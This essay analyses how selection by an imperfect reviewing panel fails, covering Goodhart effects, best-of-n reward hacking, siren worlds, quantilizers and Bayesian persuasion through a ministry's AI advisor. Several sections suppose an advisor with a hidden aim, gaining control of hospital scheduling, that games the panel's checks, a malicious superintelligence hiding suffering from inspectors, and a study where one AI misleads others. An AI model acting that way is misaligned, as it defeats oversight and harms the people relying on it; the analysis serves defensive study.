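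The word "catastrophic" in both titles is misleading here. A reader of Thomas and Kwa's post objected that doing no better than without selection just leaves you where you started. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill while it learns another. Their technical follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that if error is independent of soundness, selection can never do worse on average than a random choice. For any given size of error, a plan needs some minimum soundness to pass the threshold, and excluding plans below that minimum cannot lower the average. Heavy tails alone can therefore make a strict panel useless, but they cannot make the plans it approves worse on average than unscreened ones.

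### What happens without independence

The uneven errors did make approvals worse, because in that case the size of the panel's errors depended on how good the plans were. The theorems exclude this by assuming that errors are independent of plan quality. Kwa and colleagues accept that this assumption seems false in practice.

It is also hard to weaken. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, soundness follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reviewers judge very good and very bad plans perfectly, but their estimates of middling plans, those with a soundness between −1 and 1, have an error with a variance of 4. Their estimates are right on average for every kind of plan. Yet the approved plans have an average soundness of about 0.57 at a threshold of 2 and about 0.32 at a threshold of 4, because only middling plans can get a lucky score and there are many of them.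 As the threshold rises further, the average never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, which supports the same point.) If the estimates of every plan had the larger error, the average would grow without limit.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a more extreme case, in which an evaluator is right on average about every plan but makes errors that grow very quickly as plans get worse. The highest scores then go mostly to terrible plans that the evaluator happened to overrate, so selecting for high scores does worse than choosing at random.

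There is little evidence on which kind of error people make. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, AI systems that score text as a stand-in for human ratings. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. For random strings, one reward model's scores also looked roughly normal, while the other's were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for unusually high-scoring strings, but this raised scores only modestly. These results suggest that error is light-tailed in those two models, but they aren't evidence about ministry experts. They also don't show whether the error is independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence explains why other researchers found that strong selection on such scores made outputs worse.

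### Extremal effects and Goodhart's curse

Another reader of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted that the error should be treated as random at all. The reader wrote that a good expert forms a good opinion of an ordinary proposal, but that the ordinary relationship breaks down completely if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this general kind of breakdown an extremal Goodhart effect. Selecting for very high scores leads to cases where the score and the goal are related differently than in the cases people observed. They say this can happen because the measure was a simplification that was accurate only in the usual range, or because a different process produces the extreme cases.

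The second cause fits the ministry well. Suppose that, in the experts' experience, plans that answered every objection had been through months of review by people who knew the hospitals. An AI advisor can write such a plan in a minute by listing likely objections and answering each one. Its plan can then get the same top score without that review, so the experts' record with human plans no longer shows how far to trust the score.

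This breakdown can happen without anyone intending it. An advisor that tries to cause it raises separate problems, which Manheim and Garrabrant classify as adversarial Goodhart effects.

Some AI safety writers call the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse." A powerful search for high scores on an imperfect measure tends to find options that the measure overrates, even if the measure is right on average and the search doesn't favor errors.

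### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy that they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the decision-maker writes down a prior, meaning a probability distribution for how good such options usually are, and a description of how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' theorem then combines these with each estimate. If everything is normal, the result is

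corrected value = *m* + *w* × (estimate − *m*)

where *m* is the prior mean and *w* is the variance of true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. This moves each estimate towards the prior mean, which statisticians call shrinkage, and it moves unreliable estimates further. In the first normal model *w* is one half, so an estimate of 2.64 becomes 1.32 and the disappointment disappears.

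When every estimate is equally reliable, the correction lowers the high estimates but leaves the order of the plans unchanged. When some estimates are less reliable than others, it can change which plan is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post recommending the method, gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The other nine held 45 each, but their labels were very unreliable, and the highest read 60.

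In the example with the ten plans, the correction repairs almost all of the damage. If the prior uses the true values' mean of −5 and standard deviation of 15, *w* is 0.98 for the familiar plans and 0.02 for the untried ones. A familiar plan with an estimate of 10 is corrected to 9.7. To match it, an untried plan would need an estimate of about 665, which would take an error of almost seven standard deviations.

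But the ministry has to know which plans are untried and how wrong its panel tends to be about them. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, argues that the remedy assumes a correct prior, which real decision-makers rarely have. He thinks regressional effects call for calibration, which means comparing past estimates with results and correcting any consistent error, for example by lowering a new estimate when many past ones were too high. Calibration does not protect against extremal effects, because few past cases have extreme scores. *AISC team report* notes that the best actions usually lie away from the cases an AI system's designers have data on, where the system has to rely heavily on its prior.

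Under the two models in the heavy-tail table, a plan with a plausibility of 10 has a corrected value of 5 if persuasion is normal, but about 0.4 if it is heavy-tailed. The ministry could not easily tell from its records which figure to use, because the two models give similar results at the thresholds ordinary plans reach.

Choosing the highest-ranked plan also favors plans whose estimates were wrongly corrected. Suppose the ministry misclassifies one of the five untried plans as familiar. The correction then barely changes that plan's unreliable estimate, and the plan ranks first about 37% of the time. In a list of 100 plans, with 90 familiar plans and ten untried ones misclassified as familiar, one of the misclassified plans would rank first about 99% of the time.

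## What turns up when advice is searched for until it passes?

A ministry that dislikes the advisor's plan can keep asking for others until the panel approves one. Asking repeatedly makes an approval more likely, whether or not the advisor has anything sound to offer. The effect on the quality of the approved plan depends mainly on how the ministry chooses. If it stops at the first plan that passes, then on a single question that plan is as likely to be sound as one approved on the first try. If it collects many plans and keeps the most convincing one, it favours whatever impresses the panel most.

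### Asking again after a rejection

Suppose the ministry wants a plan that ends the epidemic within a month without closing anything, and no such plan exists. The advisor still writes plans that claim to do this, and each has a 5% chance of passing the panel. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* plans passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 plans and 92% for 50.

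The panel judges the fiftieth plan as strictly as the first. But a minister who hears only that the panel approved a plan will trust it just as much whether it was the first plan submitted or the fiftieth.

When the advisor does have sound plans, repeated asking is less worrying. With the panel from the three-class example, a ministry gets an approved plan 66% of the time if it can ask only once, and 96% of the time if it can ask up to three times. The mix of approved plans is the same either way, because the third plan comes from the same source as the first. The ministry's expected harm rises only because it acts more often.

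This result holds for one question, or for many questions that are equally hard. Suppose instead that the ministry has 100 questions. For 90 of them, 60% of the advisor's plans are sound, and for the other 10, none are. The panel approves every sound plan and 5% of unsound ones. The ministry keeps asking each question until a plan passes or it reaches a limit.

| Most requests per question | Questions with an approved plan | Unsound share of approved plans |
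|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 4.1% |
| 5 | 92 | 5.6% |
| 20 | 96 | 9.7% |
| 50 | 99 | 12.2% |

Nearly all the questions with sound answers get a plan that passes within a few requests, so later requests go mostly to questions that have no sound answer. Of the plans that first pass between the 6th and the 20th request, 86% are unsound. After five rejections, the chance that a question has no sound answer has risen from 10% to 92%, so the ministry could sensibly conclude that the advisor can't answer it. If an unsound plan does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the ministry should give up after four requests, and if it does more than about 23 times as much, the ministry should not ask at all.

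Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in computer code. They had language models attempt short programming tasks many times and accepted solutions that passed the few tests supplied with each task. They counted an accepted solution as a false pass if it failed a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the supplied tests contained only whole numbers.

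The false-pass rate rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and false passes were more common on the hard tasks that remained. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each false pass. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

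Weaker models also had higher false-pass rates. Even with unlimited attempts, many of them could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o. All of these models are old now, but the argument does not depend on how capable they were, because accuracy with unlimited attempts cannot exceed the share of passing solutions that are correct.

The size of the effect is less certain. The false-pass rate rose steeply for one model and slowly for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Their supplied tests also never rejected a correct solution, whereas a panel of experts often would.

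The false passes in this experiment were also less polished than the correct solutions. For example, they followed the requested naming conventions less often. The tests checked only what the code did on a few inputs, so neat code had no advantage. Answers that pass a check therefore do not have to be unusually attractive. But a panel that reads plans and forms an impression rewards neatness, so its false passes are more likely to be well written.

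### Keeping the best of many

Stroebl and colleagues distinguish accepting or rejecting each candidate, as their tests did, from ranking several candidates and keeping the best. AI developers use the second method, called best-of-*n* selection, when they have a model write *n* answers, score each with a reward model and keep the highest-scoring one.

Ranking can greatly change the mix of selected plans. Suppose 2% of plans are manipulative, and the panel always finds these more convincing than the others. The panel's top-ranked plan is then manipulative whenever the pool contains at least one manipulative plan.

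| Plans in the pool | Chance that the best-rated plan is manipulative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

The assumption that manipulative plans always win is the worst case. If the best-rated plans were sound, a larger pool would help. In every case, keeping the best of *n* can raise the probability of choosing a given kind of plan to at most *n* times its share of the pool, because the ministry can only choose a kind of plan that the pool contains.

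Experiments on best-of-*n* selection show that accuracy can rise and then fall as the pool of answers grows. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 answers each to problems with known solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing the answer that a reward model scored highest gave 79.3% accuracy at the best pool size but only 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a harder set of mixed reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model is roughly right about typical answers, but a large pool also contains unusual ones that score well for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as formatting.

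Their remedy is to penalize unusual answers. They trained a second network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer. Its predictions are poor for answers unlike the ones it trained on, so the size of its error shows how unusual an answer is. They tried subtracting this penalty from the reward model's score, and also using the penalty alone, which amounts to picking the most typical answer. The table gives accuracy at the best pool size, then with 512 answers.

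| Problems | Score alone | Score minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline in every case. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K problems, and on the other two sets the model did best when they ignored the reward model's score. The method suits these tests because a correct answer usually looks much like other answers. A ministry that marked down unusual plans would also mark down the plan to vaccinate schoolchildren first. It would be safer from strange failures but would get less of the advice it consulted the advisor for.

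Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to describe the possible patterns in general. As the pool grows, they write, the true quality of the selected answer can

- keep improving,
- improve and then decline,
- decline and then improve, or
- decline from the start.

Their theorem that there is never more than one turning point, whatever the relation between score and true quality, is too broad. Suppose that an answer whose score beats a fraction *u* of all answers has a true quality of *u* − 0.5*u*¹⁰ + 0.1*u*¹⁰⁰. The expected quality of the best-rated answer then rises until the pool contains 7 answers, falls until it contains about 140, and rises again. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. This may be common, but the ministry cannot check it from the scores.

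One of their experiments shows that selection can fail even when the score is wrong for only a small share of answers. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the score equal to true quality, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, keeping the best-scoring answer did noticeably worse than a gentler selection rule once pools reached about 50 answers. A pool of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one answer from the top 5%.

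The gentler rule picks an answer at random, with a probability that grows with its score. In their comparison it raised expected quality by about 10%. But the rule needs a setting for how strongly the score counts, which Khalaf and colleagues chose using a sample of answers whose true quality they knew. To do the same, the ministry would need a set of earlier plans with known results, written for questions similar enough to the present one.

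### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

A thought experiment about AI safety takes this kind of search to its limit. In it, the makers of a secretly malicious superintelligent AI have restricted it to designing possible future worlds and showing them to human inspectors, along with the steps that would bring each world about. If the inspectors approve a world, the steps will produce exactly that world. The AI must do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

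The AI will look for a siren world, one that the inspectors find irresistible and that hides terrible suffering. This world has to get past everything the inspectors use to judge it, including their values, their ways of exploring a world, the questions they ask after a first impression, the statistics they compute, and any clever schemes for finding out what is really going on. However ingenious these criteria are, they are much simpler than a whole future universe, so there is plenty of room for suffering that the inspectors never find.

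The deception might be quite subtle. At first the world seems complicated and rather wrong, but it contains a hint of something worth investigating. As the inspectors look further, they find support for ideas about the good life that they had only half formed, and a satisfying answer to every doubt. They come to believe they are learning what they really value, and they trust the world more the longer they study it. They cannot use this kind of inspection to tell a siren world from a world that really would teach them something.

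The malicious AI is in the story only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, anyone who searched through every possible world for the most attractive one would come across them, even if nobody was trying to deceive the searcher. One reply is that being happy may be easier than faking happiness, because a siren world needs both the suffering and the means of hiding it. Truly good worlds that pass inspection might therefore be much more common than siren worlds.

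Siren worlds are not the only danger in the thought experiment. A search for the most impressive world will tend to find a marketing world, in which everything serves to impress the inspectors. Nobody has hidden any suffering in it, and it may not contain any. But in a world that is good to live in, some resources go to things that inspectors will never notice, and people don't announce that they are happy in case someone is watching. Such a world will usually score lower than a marketing world.

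The thought experiment compares two superintelligences. One looks after people who are happy and run their own lives. The other controls a population of puppets and can make them appear to do or feel anything. If an outside observer rates both populations on a scale that the superintelligences know about, the puppets can get the higher rating, whatever the scale measures.

A marketing plan for the ministry would do well on everything the panel checks. Suppose the panel relies heavily on forecasts of deaths in hospital. A search through enough plans will find one that sends dying patients home early, which lowers the forecast without saving anyone. The advisor need not have seen this as a trick or thought about it at all.

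In the thought experiment, adding more checks does not remove the problem, because the search then selects for passing those checks too. If the inspectors read a summary, then run an automated test and finally take a brief look at the world, the search will find worlds that have good summaries, pass the test and look appealing to the inspectors.

This is right about an unlimited search but too pessimistic about a limited one. Suppose the ministry uses three independent checks, and each passes 1% of bad plans. One bad plan in a million then passes all three. The chance that at least one passes is only 0.1% in a pool of 1,000 bad plans, but nearly 100% in a pool of ten million. Extra checks increase the searching needed to find a bad plan that passes them all, so they are useful as long as the search does not grow by the same factor.

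### Does searching less help?

The thought experiment's recommendation is to search less, either by settling for an acceptable world or by looking at fewer worlds. One critic doubted that this followed. Suppose we divide all the worlds that meet a loose standard into small groups. On average, a group will contain the same proportion of acceptable worlds as the whole set, so looking at only one group doesn't change the expected proportion. Any claim that a particular smaller set is better or worse needs a reason.

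The reply was that the proportion doesn't matter, because even a single siren or marketing world in the pool will come top. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random pool of 10¹⁰² worlds will contain about 100 acceptable worlds, and the chance that it contains a siren or marketing world is about one in 10¹⁸. A random pool of 10¹²¹ worlds will almost certainly contain at least one siren or marketing world.

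Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different ways of choosing a world. The critic is right if the inspectors take the first world that passes, and the chance of getting a siren world is then the share of passing worlds that are siren worlds. If they take the top-ranked world, the size of the pool matters in the way the reply describes.

The critic accepted that the most impressive world is probably not the best one, but asked why it should be any worse than a random world that passes. If impressiveness and goodness are unrelated among the worlds that pass, choosing the most impressive one does no harm on average. A large pool does harm only if, near the top of the ranking, more impressive worlds tend to be worse.

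Another participant gave a reason to expect this. Making a world better gets harder as it approaches perfection, while exploiting a bias in the inspectors stays about as hard as before. At some point, misleading the inspectors becomes the easiest way to improve their impression. Whether this applies to epidemic plans depends on how much the panel can still learn from a better plan. A panel choosing between a poor plan and a decent one will mostly reward real improvements, but if it must choose between a hundred excellent-looking plans, most of the remaining differences may be in presentation.

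The critic also suggested that the intuition in favour of ordinary acceptable worlds might rest on an unstated assumption. When people imagine a random acceptable world, they tend to imagine a likely one. People have worked to bring likely worlds about, so those worlds already reflect human values to some extent, while a world chosen only for its score may not.

Another objection is that nobody can, in practice, search through 10¹²¹ candidates. Some critics thought the realistic danger was an AI system that designs a world directly to suit its inspectors, which does not require a large pool. A writer who revises a plan 50 times, keeping each change that the panel would like, may end up with a plan that would turn up by chance only once in many millions. In that case, the number of plans presented is a poor guide to how much searching has taken place.

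### Taking the first acceptable plan

The simplest remedy is to fix a standard in advance and adopt the first plan that meets it. A commenter proposed this for the siren worlds thought experiment, and its author agreed that it was better than ranking a large random pool. Being extremely convincing gives a very rare kind of plan no advantage under this rule, because the first plan to pass is adopted whether it just meets the standard or is impossible for any reader to resist.

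In the example where 2% of plans are manipulative and always rank highest, the top-ranked of 100 plans is manipulative 87% of the time. With the panel's usual pass rates, the first plan to pass is manipulative 2.9% of the time.

This protection depends on the standard staying moderate. If the ministry accepts only brilliant plans, it is again selecting the extremes, and with so few plans passing, a rare kind can become common among those that do. The protection also depends on what the usual plans are like. One critic of the thought experiment pointed out that if an AI system's makers got its values slightly wrong, it might produce worlds that look good but are bad, and these might be more common than truly good ones. The first acceptable world would then usually be a bad one.

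### Searching only a few options

Another remedy is to keep the pool small and fill it with options that people understand. In the thought experiment, the future depends on 25 yes-or-no decisions, which give 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, combinations. That is far fewer than the number of possible worlds, so the pool is unlikely to include a marketing world by chance. Because people consider the decisions important, the pool is also likely to include something acceptable.

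A pool of random worlds would not have this second advantage. A thousand random worlds would be fairly safe but probably all poor, and by the thought experiment's guess, finding a good one would take at least a trillion. Enlarging the pool improves the best real option but also makes the pool more likely to include something that only looks good.

The ministry could choose among the 32 combinations of five familiar measures, such as closing schools or vaccinating health workers first. Its experts know something about each measure, and there is little room for a strange plan, but the advisor can no longer propose a measure nobody has thought of. A small set of options also offers no protection if one of them is to switch on an AI system that works to please the inspectors, as might be the case for one of the 25 decisions in the thought experiment. The ministry would have the same problem if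 one of its five measures was to let the advisor run the hospitals.

### Choosing at random from the top

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the top-ranked fraction *q* of an ordinary set of actions, which is a compromise between taking any plan and taking the best-rated one. With *q* at 1%, the ministry might collect 1,000 ordinary plans, have the panel rank them, and pick one of the top ten at random. This multiplies the probability of any kind of plan by at most 1/*q*, here 100. If one ordinary plan in a million were both disastrous and irresistible, the chance of adopting such a plan would be at most one in 10,000.

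Keeping the best-rated of 100 plans gives the same limit, since it can multiply any probability by at most 100. The two rules also do about equally well on ratings. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 plans is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and a random choice from the top 1% is on average 2.67 above it. But with the random draw, the ministry can ask for very many plans without making the choice more extreme.

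MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of settling for a good enough option. MIRI argues that an agent that accepts any good enough option might build a second agent that maximises, since that would certainly meet the standard. A quantilizer would rarely do this, as long as handing everything to a maximiser is rare among ordinary actions.

The limit of 1/*q* helps only against rare failures. In the example where 2% of plans are manipulative and outrank all others, a random choice from the top 10% would be manipulative 20% of the time. A random choice from the top 1% would always be manipulative, because every plan in that group would be.

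Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a version of Taylor's guarantee that shows how to balance quality against risk. Treat the true value of a plan as its rating minus any harm that the rating misses. If this hidden harm averages at most *k* among ordinary plans, then

average true value ≥ average rating of the top fraction − *k*/*q*

Suppose the ratings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that *k* is 0.02.

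| Ministry chooses at random from | Average rating | Largest average hidden harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 20 | −16.63 |

Being more selective improves the guarantee up to a point, then makes it worse. In this example, the top 10% is a much better choice than the top 0.1%, even though its average rating is only about half as high. These are worst cases, and the hidden harm would often be smaller. But the ministry would have to estimate *k*, which requires knowing how much harm its experts miss in ordinary plans.

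The guarantee also assumes that the ratings miss only harms. Carey shows that it disappears if they can miss benefits of any size too. Suppose one ordinary plan in 1,000 has a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and another has a hidden harm of 1,000 units. The two cancel out, so ordinary plans look safe on average. If the harmful plan is in the top 1% and the beneficial one is not, a random choice from the top 1% loses 100 units on average. A panel misses benefits in this way when it finds the best plans absurd, as some experts would find the plan to vaccinate schoolchildren first. When the missed harms and missed benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only copying the ordinary plans without ranking them carries any guarantee.

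Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, including a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. An optimiser that pursued the stated score did badly on the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with a system that imitated the human demonstrations, the most selective quantilizer did much better in one task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The pinball game was the only task where the guarantee applied, and it was not the one where quantilizers did best. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule that the theorem covers.

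Even where the guarantee holds, the ministry gives up some quality, because the limit of 1/*q* applies to excellent plans as well as disastrous ones. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is to vaccinate schoolchildren first, a random choice from the top 1% will pick that plan at most 1% of the time, even if the panel recognises it as the best. A ministry that trusted its panel would want to adopt that plan whenever it appeared.

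The ministry also needs a safe set of ordinary plans to choose from. Plans that health officials wrote in earlier epidemics might do, since officials have tried such plans and know roughly how badly they can go. But those plans contain little that the advisor knows and the officials don't. Ordinary plans from the advisor may be better, but the ministry doesn't know how many of them are harmful. If 1% of them look excellent but would end in disaster, those could make up the entire top 1%, and a plan chosen at random from it would always be disastrous.

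## What can an advisor that foresees the check do?

An advisor that can predict what the panel accepts can choose its plans, or the evidence for them, so that the panel's approvals serve the advisor's aims. A panel that knows those aims and draws the right conclusions from the evidence ends up no worse off than it would with no evidence, but a panel that makes predictable mistakes can end up much worse off.

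The advisor has an aim here only in the sense that it favours plans that lead to a certain result. Suppose training left the ministry's advisor favouring plans that give it control over hospital scheduling, and nobody at the ministry knows this.

### Campbell's law

The social scientist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant named a model of adversarial Goodhart effects after him. In these effects, someone with other goals takes advantage of the measure that a decision-maker uses. The decision-maker's measure is

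*M*ᴿ = *G*ᴿ + *X*

where *G*ᴿ is the true goal and *X* is anything that raises the measure without serving the goal. For the ministry, these are the plausibility, soundness and persuasive component of the earlier normal model. The advisor knows how the panel judges plans and has a goal of its own, *G*ᴬ, which here is how much control a plan gives it. It chooses plans by the product

*M*ᴬ = *G*ᴬ × *X*

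A plan scores well on this product if it is persuasive and gives the advisor more control than average, or if it is unpersuasive and gives the advisor less. Across all possible plans, the product has no correlation with the advisor's control. (Manheim and Garrabrant state this for any normally distributed *X*, but it also requires *X* to have a mean of zero.) But the panel rejects most unpersuasive plans, so among the plans it would approve, a high product nearly always belongs to a persuasive plan that increases the advisor's control.

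This example keeps the normal model's numbers and its threshold of 2, and assumes that control also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both soundness and persuasiveness. The correlation between the product and the advisor's control is then 0 among all plans and about 0.87 among those that would pass.

| Plans the advisor submits | Share that pass | Average soundness of approved plans | Average control in approved plans |
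|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 8% | 1.32 | 0 |
| Those with a product above 0 (half) | 8% | 1.32 | 0.74 |
| Those with a product of at least 1 (about a tenth) | 15% | 1.01 | 1.25 |

In all three rows, the submitted plans give the advisor no more control on average than a random set would. An auditor who checked that average would find nothing wrong, because the bias towards the advisor appears only in the plans the panel chooses.

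The panel loses nothing in the middle row, since approved plans are as sound as before. It loses in the bottom row because a high product usually requires extreme persuasiveness. The model is also based on the assumption that the advisor's control is unrelated to soundness. If handing over the hospitals makes plans worse, the ministry loses in the middle row too.

The advisor already has an aim, so unlike the cobra breeders, it does not need a reward. It only needs to know how the panel will choose.

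### Persuading a judge who knows better

The panel in this model does not suspect anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone can also benefit from persuading a perfectly rational listener who knows what the persuader wants. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants only the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and forensic tests to run, but has to report the full outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

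With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones.

| Investigation | Convicted, out of 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
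| One that always reveals the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |

Half of the people she convicts are innocent, and she knows it. When the evidence points to guilt, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so convicting is as likely to be correct as acquitting. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts. A prosecutor who wanted to be sure could incriminate slightly fewer innocent people.)

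The prosecutor gains because the judge acquits a defendant who is 30% likely to be guilty just as she acquits one who is certainly innocent. So clearing some defendants completely loses the prosecutor no convictions, and it makes the others look guiltier. The only restriction is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with, which they do because she ends up at 50% in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%. If she convicts whenever the chance of guilt is at least *t*, where *t* is above 30%, the prosecutor can therefore get a conviction rate of at most 0.3/*t*.

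### The same model applied to advice

Suppose 100 districts are each considering a plan to hand hospital scheduling to the advisor. The plan would be sound in 30 districts and harmful in the other 70. The panel approves a plan if it judges the plan at least as likely to be sound as harmful. The advisor wants every plan approved. It chooses which simulations and historical comparisons to run, but reports the results truthfully.

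The advisor can get 60 plans approved, 30 of them unsound. Approval is still evidence of soundness, because 50% of approved plans are sound, compared with 30% of submitted plans. But the panel makes 70 correct decisions, the same number it would have made by rejecting every plan without reading it.

A reviewer who understands where the evidence came from does at least as well with it as without it, because they can always ignore it. But the panel could have gained a great deal from better evidence, and the advisor has kept all of that benefit for itself.

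The panel can recover some of the benefit by committing to a higher standard than it would otherwise choose. The figures in the table come from the same arithmetic.

| Chance of soundness that the panel requires | Plans approved | Unsound plans approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| 100% | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A strict standard helps much more here than with a fixed stack of plans, because the advisor's evidence is honest and a higher standard gives the advisor a reason to supply better evidence. This works only if better evidence exists and the panel keeps to its rule, which at a standard of 90% means rejecting a plan it thinks is 80% likely to be sound.

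The advisor's gain also depends on knowing the standard. Robertson modelled a judge who weighs the loss from a wrongful conviction more heavily than the gain from a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit even if the judge is extremely averse to this loss, but only if he does not underestimate her aversion. If he aims to make her 50% certain of guilt and she requires 60%, she convicts nobody.

A panel could take advantage of this by being hard to predict. Suppose it requires either 50% or 80%, and the advisor thinks these equally likely. If the advisor aims for 50%, it wins 60 approvals half the time and none otherwise, or 30 on average. If it aims for 80%, it wins an average of 37.5 whichever level the panel requires. The advisor would therefore aim for 80%, and the panel would approve 7.5 unsound plans on average, down from 30.

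### If the advisor can lie

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, with a rational listener, a persuader who has to be honest gains at least as much as one using any other form of communication, including those that allow lying. This is because the listener can take the reports at face value instead of discounting favourable ones as possible lies. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the persuader may withhold results without changing the outcome, as long as the listener can verify whatever the persuader does report and knows what investigation took place.

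*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a persuader that can sometimes replace an honest report with any message it likes, when the listener cannot tell whether a report has been replaced. In the 100-district example, suppose the advisor replaces 20% of the reports with favourable ones, and the panel knows this rate. The advisor can still win 60 approvals, but its honest tests must pass only 29% of unsound plans, down from 43%. If it replaces more than three in seven reports, a favourable report no longer makes a plan at least 50% likely to be sound, and the panel approves nothing.

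These results require a reviewer who can work out how likely each report would be if the plan were sound and if it were unsound. In a forum post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, an economist suggested using the model to study persuasive AI. One difficulty raised in the discussion there is that listing the possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. A judge has to consider only guilt and innocence, but the ministry's experts would need to consider all the ways an epidemic plan could fail, including some that only the advisor knows.

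### Reviewers with weaknesses to exploit

A panel that misunderstands the evidence loses the protection the judge had. Suppose the panel believes that all sound plans and 10% of unsound ones pass the advisor's simulation, as they might pass a neutral scientist's test. In fact, the advisor chose a simulation that every plan passes. After each pass, the panel thinks the plan is 81% likely to be sound, so it approves all 100 plans, including the 70 unsound ones. It makes 30 correct decisions, but would have made 70 by rejecting every plan.

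The panel has only misjudged how hard the test was, which is a fairly ordinary mistake. An advisor that knows the panel well could look for the mistakes that matter most to its own aims and avoid topics on which the panel is hard to fool.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) found losses of this kind when AI systems received advice from another AI system. The study gave six recent language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, three kinds of task: finding a safe download among real websites that included malicious ones, choosing the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, and picking the one proposed code change that fixed a security flaw. The advisor was another language model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and was told either to help or to mislead.

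Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it by about 41 percentage points, to roughly 30%. Models that did better without advice were not significantly better at resisting misleading advice. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks, but misleading advice caused large average drops in success in all three kinds of task.

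The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible), the average rating was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The researchers conclude that the models trusted the advisor too readily and did not use their own ability to assess its advice. These results are for language models, and a panel of experts might have different weaknesses.

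The proposed remedy separates the advice from the decision. One query extracts the advisor's recommended action. Another rates that action without access to the advisor's arguments, and a third picks an action without any advice. A formula then combines the results, using a running estimate of how useful the advisor is. This raised success under misleading advice by 36 percentage points but lowered it under helpful advice by 17. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18 points under misleading advice and lowered it by 16 under helpful advice.

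### Why a good record can mislead

In these experiments the advisor had the same aim throughout a task, so a running estimate of its usefulness could help. Such an estimate would be much worse at catching an advisor that gives good advice on nearly every question and bad advice on one important one.

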